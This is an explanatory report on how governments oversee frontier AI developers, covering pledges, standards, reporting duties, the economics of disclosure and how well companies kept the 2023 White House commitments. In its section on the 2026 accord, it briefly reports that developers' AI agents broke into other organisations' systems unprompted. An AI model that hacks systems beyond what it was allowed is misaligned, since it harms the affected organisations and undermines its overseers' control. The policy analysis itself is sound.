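# Voluntary and mandatory tools for overseeing advanced AI: standards, open calls and reporting duties

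## What makes an oversight tool voluntary or mandatory

A government that wants to oversee advanced AI needs agreed rules of good practice and information about what developers are building and what goes wrong. It can ask for both through pledges, voluntary standards and open calls for submissions, or require them by law through reporting duties, audits and orders to hand over information. The relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

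In 2023, OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, and the UK hosted the first AI safety summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws and pledges, describes how the US federal government then came to oppose state laws on frontier AI, while later summits shifted to investment and adoption. California's law nevertheless took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Voluntary and mandatory tools now often apply to the same companies.

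### What governments cannot see

Developers know more than any government about the models they make. Once a model is released, outsiders can learn some of what the developer knows from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by the company's own staff produces no such signals. A regulator has no independent way to learn that the model exists, what it can do or what the company uses it for.

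According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises Axios interviews in which insiders say this gap had become large by late 2026. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model family, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The public learns of such a proof because mathematicians publish their work, but it has no comparable way to learn of a worrying result in a company's own safety tests unless the company or a law provides one.

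Internal models also tend to run with fewer safeguards and more access. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can write code or launch training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the facts an outsider would need to judge the danger, including how much more capable the internal model is than the public one, how long it works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California's law and the EU's code of practice both provide for some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies these details.

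Most AI duties begin only at release, while regulators in other dangerous industries get information earlier. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial plans before and during testing. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in AI regulation. A regulator can demand documents only from a company that it knows the law covers, but the company holds the facts that settle coverage, such as the amount of computing used. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, though they need not list their internal models. Government scientists also can't simply rebuild a model to study it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

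### Two jobs and three tools

One job of oversight is to close this gap by gathering information about what developers do. The other is to set standards for what they should do. Each is of limited use alone. A government may learn that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but not know whether the test was any good. It may also have an excellent testing standard without knowing who follows it.

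Most standards are voluntary consensus standards, which are technical documents agreed by the members of a standards body. Nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Open calls are public invitations that anyone may answer or ignore. They mostly gather information, as when the White House asked in February 2025 for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Some ask for technical designs instead of opinions, and the winning design can become a standard. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give an authority specified information, at set intervals or after a set event. For example, developers covered by California's law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

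Several bodies write the standards or receive the reports:

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US federal standards agency, and companies may take or leave most of its guidance.
- CAISSI is NIST's AI centre, earlier called CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ("Super intelligence" has been the federal term for AI since autumn 2026.)
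- ISO and IEC are international organisations, made up of national members, that publish joint standards on AI.
- CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, write the standards that support the EU's AI Act.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is also responsible for codes of practice and guidelines, notes the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).
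- Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives incident reports from developers and the public, and developers' summaries of the risks of internal use.
- New York's AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), sits within the state's financial regulator and will do similar work from January 2027.

### From invitation to licence

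Oversight tools range from fully voluntary to fully mandatory. In between, a company may be free to refuse but face consequences for refusing, or be required to act but free to choose how.

| Step | Who decides the content | Who must act | What happens to a company that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The authority that issues it | Nobody | Nothing, in law |
| Safety pledge | The company, sometimes in talks with governments | Nobody has to promise; a company that did should keep its word | Bad press, and possibly a case for deceiving customers |
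| Standard demanded by buyers or insurers | A standards body or testing centre that the buyer or insurer trusts | Whoever wants the contract or the cover | Lost sales; dearer insurance, or none |
| Comply-or-explain | The law names the topics, the company picks the practice | Every company under the law must follow a practice or say that it does not | Penalties for silence or falsehood, none for an honest "no" |
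| Presumption of conformity | The law sets the goal, a standards body the details | Every company under the law must reach the goal, by the standard or another way | It must prove by its own means that it meets the law |
| Duty with fines | The legislature or regulator | Every company under the law | Fines and orders |
| Licence | The regulator | Anyone who wants to operate | It may not operate |

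R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order calls this a "voluntary framework", and on paper a developer can decline without breaking any rule.

A safety pledge is a public promise to follow certain safety practices, with no law requiring the company to make it. Twenty companies have signed the best-known one, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Such a promise has a little legal weight once it is public, because US law forbids deceiving customers and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, could treat a broken safety promise much as it treats a false advertisement. The commission could act only on what the company chose to say,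 which gives companies a reason to promise vaguely. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to vetted organisations. CSIS judges this consistent with the Seoul pledge, and adds that no authority could have required it.

Buyers can put more pressure on a company than a pledge does, without any new law. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Insurers can also apply pressure by refusing cover to a company that ignores a standard. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the company wants the customer or the policy, and buyers have no such influence over a model that the company only uses internally.

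Comply-or-explain rules are a light form of legal obligation. California's statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide its substance. They have "to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, and a company can meet that duty even if it discloses a weak practice. They must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, according to the law firm Sidley. This gives voluntary standards some legal weight without requiring anyone to follow them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

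The European Union ties standards to law more tightly. The AI Act states its goals in general terms, and CEN and CENELEC fill in the details in harmonised standards, written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the law until someone shows otherwise. The standard is optional, but a company that uses its own method has to prove that the method meets the law's requirements, and few lawyers will recommend that. Late standards may also delay the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk AI systems (those used in hiring, for example) from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards would be ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

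Legal duties backed by fines are more clearly mandatory. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even under a mandatory duty, a developer may choose much of the content. In New York, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own published framework, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

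A company that needs a licence may not start the licensed activity until the regulator agrees. Neither the EU nor any US state licenses frontier models. New York comes closest because, according to LexBlog, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there. This is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved, because the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and the office that receives it does not decide whether the model is safe.

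A tool's formal label can also mislead, and what a company can expect if it refuses is a better guide. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the "voluntary" order, the federal government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and the government began approving access "customer by customer", according to a company memo cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a federal AI bill, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight." (quoted in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Gorge News Center, 2026). No published rule obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a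 rival take two models offline, so the request was much closer to mandatory than its wording suggests.

### Five tests of a tool

How voluntary or mandatory a tool is does not determine whether it works. A report written by invitation can be more useful than one written under threat of a fine. Five tests allow a fairer comparison of these tools.

A voluntary tool covers only those who choose to take part, and a law can also leave developers out by setting a threshold. The EU applies its heaviest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two. It relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI because developers often do not publish how much computation they use for training.

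Oversight tools also differ in candour, meaning whether developers' reports include the bad news. The state laws do less to ensure this than one might expect. Developers must give the authorities summaries of their internal risk assessments, but Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York provides a way to check a summary against the data behind it. Under a legal duty to report, authorities can punish a developer for staying silent, but they have trouble dealing with a bland report that no one verifies.

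At present, an authority often cannot compare two companies' reports directly, because the same rating can mean different things. In the company frameworks collected in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a "High" rating at OpenAI calls for safeguards and security controls, while at Meta it means that the company does not release the model.

Oversight tools differ in how fast they deliver information and how fast they can be changed. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Legislation takes far longer. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, but the law starts in January 2027, a long time in a field where the best systems improve from month to month. Invitations should be much faster than legislation, but they are not always. The review framework under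 the June 2026 order was still unfinished when the White House approached OpenAI.

The last test is whether the tool can survive a change of government or a tougher market. Competition can weaken pledges, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Legal duties can end when the government changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs, and his successor revoked it on his first day in office. A statute is harder to undo, but lawmakers can still repeal or suspend it. A discussion draft in Congress, published in June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

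## Why companies disclose or withhold safety information

An AI developer that has tested its model for dangerous abilities can publish all of the results, some of them or none. Economists have studied this choice since around 1980, mostly for ordinary products. Their early work found that, under certain conditions, companies will voluntarily reveal almost everything, so no disclosure law is necessary. Much of the later work explains why companies often withhold information.

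### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can print it on the label for free, and cannot get away with a lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and prints the true number. The argument works even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, who has the most to gain from misleading people. Grossman credits Paul Milgrom with a game-theoretic version of the argument, and economists call the result "unravelling".

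In a hypothetical market, developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay in proportion to the safety they expect. If every developer kept quiet, buyers would assume the average score of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing its score. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so every company above 25 would publish too. The average among those still silent would then fall to 12.5, and the process would continue until only the company with the lowest score had nothing to gain by publishing.

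For all companies to disclose voluntarily, they must know their own safety scores and be able to publish them for free. Buyers must care about safety, be able to check what they read, and assume the worst about any company that discloses nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the result also depends on antifraud statutes strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Vague claims do not count as disclosure. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can check because nobody has defined "best". Customers learn just as little when a developer calls its model "safe".

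Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check quality but can see a failure. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss does not have to prove any skill. A seller who offers less than full cover reveals that the product is worse. An AI developer could promise to pay for any harm its model causes a customer, but the promise is worth only what the company could pay, so it is weakest for the catastrophic harms that worry governments most.

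### What cost and ignorance do to the result

Disclosure usually has drawbacks for a company. The company has to pay for verification, and the information may help competitors or people who want to sue it. A detailed account of an AI risk could also help someone to cause it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general findings widely but sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

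Suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 15 points. Let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it gets t − 15. If it stays silent, buyers value it at the average of all silent companies, whose scores run from 0 to t, so it gets t/2. Therefore:

t − 15 = t/2, which gives t = 30.

Every company with a score below 30 stays silent, and buyers correctly value the silent group at 15. A company with a score of 29 would net only 14 after the publishing cost of 15, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it apart from a company with a score of 2. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

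Managers may also withhold information whose release would move the share price without hurting the firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do so because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or doesn't have the information.

Take 100 companies that have tested their models, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and another 100 that have not tested and whose true scores also average 50. The untested companies have nothing to publish. Among the tested ones, those below some threshold t hide their results; there are t of them, and they average t/2. Buyers value silence at the average of this mixed group, and the company at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals its own score:

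(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t

Multiplying out gives 5,000 + t²/2 = 100t + t², or t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. So about 41 of the 100 tested companies hide a poor result among the 100 companies that have no result to publish. Poor results are harder to hide when testing is more common. If 90 percent of companies have tested, the threshold falls to about 24. If only half have tested and publishing also carries a 15-point penalty, it rises to about 57.

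Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that both cases belong to one model, in which each company has a private cost of disclosing that outsiders can only guess at. In the first case the cost is the same for every company. In Dye's it is either zero or infinite, since a company without evidence cannot publish. Where disasters are frequent enough, a company with moderately bad news may publish it despite the cost so that nobody suspects something far worse, contrary to the common belief that a cost always produces silence. When they fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found a good deal of voluntary bad news, which the simpler models rule out. Thresholds like 30 and 41 therefore indicate the direction of the effect, but real companies will not divide so cleanly.

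### Do audiences read silence as bad news?

This reasoning assumes that readers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to reveal private information and a receiver acted on what was or wasn't revealed. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They had sound reasons to do so, because they predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who buy AI services or vote on AI laws seldom get such feedback.

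Small errors by the audience matter a lot. If disclosure is free but buyers value silent companies at 10 points more than their true average, the disclosure threshold t solves t = t/2 + 10, and every company below 20 keeps quiet. A 10-point disclosure cost would have the same effect. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of buyers who always assume high safety weakens the incentive to disclose. In a similar game, Hagenbach and Saucet found in *Motivated Skepticism* that people are less sceptical when scepticism would lead to a conclusion they would rather not believe. Investors in an AI company, or a government that is counting on its models, may have the same bias.

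Restaurant hygiene grades provide a test of unravelling outside the laboratory. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced grades that restaurants could choose to post online. Unravelling predicts that nearly all restaurants except the worst would post theirs. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Posting generally fell as results got worse, which fits the theory, but the best A-grade restaurants also posted less often than weaker A-grade ones. They think the most likely explanation is that some of the best restaurants show confidence by not advertising their grades. If so, a missing grade is hard to interpret, because it could mean a restaurant did very well or very badly.

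Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospitalisations for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. The study became a standard argument for disclosure rules. However, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected better data and could not confirm the fall in hospitalisations. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California and distorted the original comparison.

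In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the fall in illness was clear only in comparison with central and northern California. Compared with the rest of Southern California, it was statistically insignificant, as one would expect if the outbreak explained much of it. The alternative is that one county's grade cards improved health across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, responded by asking whether those cards could have immediately cut illness by a fifth throughout the southern part of the state, which seems unlikely.

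The people who read an AI company's disclosures may not be the people its systems harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can distort even mandatory disclosure. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about "material" risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings from before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company had never named that type of risk. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

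In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already named in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet named no such risk in either its earlier or its later filing. The researchers' method is generous to companies because it counts a general sentence about the right type of harm as a match. Even when the researchers accepted a mention of any AI harm, a quarter of incidents had no match. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

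### To report or to hide

A reporting duty adds a penalty for silence. Take a company that cares only about money and has just had an incident that the law requires it to report. Let C be the cost of reporting, which includes lawyers, embarrassment and perhaps a delayed release. If the company hides the incident, the authority finds out with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The company reports only if

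C < p × F.

California can seek a fine of at most $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000, so the company will report an incident that costs it $40,000 to admit but hide one that would cost it $5 million in lost contracts. Better detection alone could not fix this, because even a certain fine of $1 million is less than the $5 million loss. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. The European Union's maximum fine can be higher than that. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million, so the expected fine at the same chance of discovery is €30 million.

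A flat fine for failing to report tends to bring in reports of minor incidents and miss those that are more damaging to admit, although serious incidents are also harder to hide. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose stress tests, in which staff try to defeat the company's own safeguards, if the results show that the safeguards are weak. Such a report is evidence against the company that files it. Instead of raising the fine, an authority can reduce the harm a company suffers by reporting. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for those who report, and warned that without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Aviation regulators offer some immunity for the same reason.

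Real companies are not quite this calculating. Their staff may want to do the right thing, and a scandal over a cover-up can hurt the company far more than the fine would, which has the same effect as raising F. The calculation is most useful as a guide to how the least scrupulous company covered by a law would behave.

It also leaves out companies that comply by writing something harmless. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risks were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks even if they had little exposure to them, so investors learned less from a larger volume of disclosure.

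### The incentive not to look

A company can also avoid having to report a risk by not testing for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their product does. Without a disclosure duty, testing carries little risk, since a company can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. With a duty, it has to publish both. The duty also makes customers less suspicious of companies that haven't tested, because they no longer think those companies may be hiding a bad result. Both effects weaken the incentive to test.

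In one of their examples, nine in ten customers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm it does to a customer is 4 with a probability of one quarter and otherwise 6, so the expected harm is 5.5. Production costs nothing, and testing costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the others.

Suppose companies must disclose their test results. An untested company can sell only to the keenest tenth of customers, at a price of 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, so it earns 0.15 per potential customer. A tested company with good results can sell to everyone at a price of 1 and earns 1. One with bad results sells to the keenest tenth at the same price and earns 0.1. The average for a tested company is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.33. Testing therefore adds 0.18, which is less than the cost of the cheapest test. Without the duty, a company with bad results discloses nothing and earns the same as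 an untested one. Customers know this, so they expect more harm from companies that disclose nothing, about 5.7.

| | Duty to disclose | No duty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of an untested company | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Average profit of a tested company, before paying for the test | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gain from testing | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Who tests | Nobody | The half whose test costs 0.2 |
| Net benefit to society | 0.15 | 0.16 |

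The advantage of having no duty to disclose is tiny here, and Polinsky and Shavell chose the numbers to show that such an advantage is possible. If the probability of low harm is 80 percent instead of 25 percent, the same half of companies test with or without the duty, and society does better with it (0.79 versus 0.70). They could not find a simple condition that determines which case applies.

The effect of disclosure rules depends on liability, however. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, so bad news does not hurt sales, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure give the same result. Under negligence, a company that took proper care pays nothing. Customers still bear the harm, so bad news can still hurt sales and the company still has a reason to withhold it.

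This model of disclosure fits AI only in part. It counts only harm to customers. If a danger falls mainly on other people, buyers may ignore it, and the market then gives companies little reward for testing, whether or not they must disclose the results. Developers also have to test their AI systems to make them work, so a disclosure law is unlikely to stop testing altogether. More plausibly, it would discourage optional studies of unlikely but serious dangers, especially if a bad result would oblige the company to delay a release.

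Governments could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A minimum testing duty for AI would also have gaps, and they would matter more because the models change so fast.

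A testing requirement would still stop companies from claiming ignorance. When everyone knows that every company has tested, silence can only mean a bad result, and in the hundred-point example with free disclosure, the threshold drops from 41 back to 0. California's law instead relies on whatever risk assessments a developer chooses to make. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had warned that transparency is only as useful as the information developers have, and for that reason called independent risk assessment essential. Outside evaluators can examine risks that a developer would prefer not to, if they have access to the model and permission to test it.

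### Volunteering to head off a law

Companies sometimes do more than their customers or the current law would reward, because they fear a stricter law. Segerson and Miceli modelled this for polluters in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator and a company negotiate a voluntary agreement, knowing that the legislature may impose a law if they fail. The company signs if the agreement costs less than the law's expected cost, which is the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. If a law would cost the company $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company will accept an agreement that costs up to $4 million.

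The regulator may also prefer an agreement, since companies that choose their own methods can often reach the same goal more cheaply. If they can do it at half the price, $4 million buys a guaranteed 80 percent of the protection that the law would bring. But a company that bargains well will offer less. The regulator's alternative is a 40 percent chance of full protection, so it might accept a guaranteed 40 percent, which costs the company only $2 million. Whether the public gets closer to 80 percent or 40 percent depends on which side needs the agreement more.

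When voluntary action by an industry can prevent regulation, each company would prefer that the others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. They found that some companies have an incentive to take part even though the rest benefit without contributing. By the same logic, signing a safety pledge can be in some AI developers' interest even if others benefit without signing. Safety work inside an AI company is also harder to measure than pollution, so a developer can more easily sign an agreement and then do less than it promised.

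In these models, voluntary action depends on a believable threat of regulation. If the chance of a law that would cost a company $10 million falls from 40 to 10 percent, the most the company will spend voluntarily falls from $4 million to $1 million. The draft in Congress that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years could therefore also weaken voluntary efforts, unless companies expect a federal law to replace the state laws.

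## Company safety pledges and how far they are kept

A safety pledge usually starts when a government wants quick action and companies prefer a voluntary promise to regulation. They agree on a short text. Each company then decides what the text requires of it, does the work and chooses how much to publish about it. No authority is responsible for checking compliance. A company that breaks its pledge risks bad publicity and, in some cases, legal action for deceiving consumers.

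AI developers have signed three major pledges since 2023:

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share and publish information about risks | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, stop if a model cannot be kept within them | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
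| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though companies should explain how they involve outsiders | An auditor, chosen in a way the text leaves open |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first version covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders had promised little. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The pledges stayed in place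 when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company agreed to publish a framework defining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and twelve of the twenty companies had published one by the end of that year. The weakness is that each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them later.

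Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

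The accord has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems without being asked to.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
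- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer is broader than most AI law because it applies during training, before any release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

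The accord's main new element is the outside auditor, but its text leaves almost everything about the auditor's job undefined. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that nobody has settled who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies also appear free to keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and giving that firm a scope narrow enough to miss the main risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes this kind of conflict and asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. She runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the gap is clear from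 the accord's text.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by inviting evaluators from the consultancy Accenture to work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. They may report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, Anthropic pays them directly for now but wants public or pooled funding in the long run.

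### Scoring the 2023 promises

Only the first of these pledges is old enough for a thorough test. Wang and colleagues turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Three of them cover the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. A company earned one point each for describing its cybersecurity for weights, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

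The researchers then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on about a quarter of the scores is high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the pledge's vague wording and uneven company documents.

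OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The average was about 53 percent.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two points out of three. (The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible with those scores.) Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through their agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute.

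Every company reported what its models can do, but this information is also advertising, and the companies would probably have published it without a pledge. The highest average score, 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think the gap more likely arose because the promises already suited the early signatories' business than because those companies had slightly more time to publish evidence. Both groups had more than 15 months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. Neither comparison shows that signing changed what companies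 did, because those that already did most of what the pledge asked had the least to lose by signing early.

The study's main limit is that it measures what companies published, while only the sixth commitment in the pledge, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that scored zero on model weights may have poor security, or it may have good security and not want to reveal the details to potential thieves. As in Dye's model, an outsider cannot tell which. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators in public, so the others could probably have said more without helping an attacker.

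The scoring is also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. OpenAI's score of 83 percent therefore means that it produced some evidence on 25 points, and does not measure how safe the company is.

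Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as success, suit their promises to each type of company, and require evidence the public can check, such as a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord does badly on all three, since it does not define a "robust" control, makes the same demands of a chipmaker as of a company that mainly trains models, and requires no public report.

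The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness run by some of the same researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about a model's data, computing power, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the 2025 edition's revised questions and the addition of developers such as xAI and DeepSeek. In that edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so companies in the same business can choose very different levels of openness.

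### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. It published the first version of the card about three weeks later. Under the 2023 commitments, Google had promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases. It said that the March release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. Critics saw a broken promise because anyone could already use the model, though Google could answer that the pledge never defined "release".

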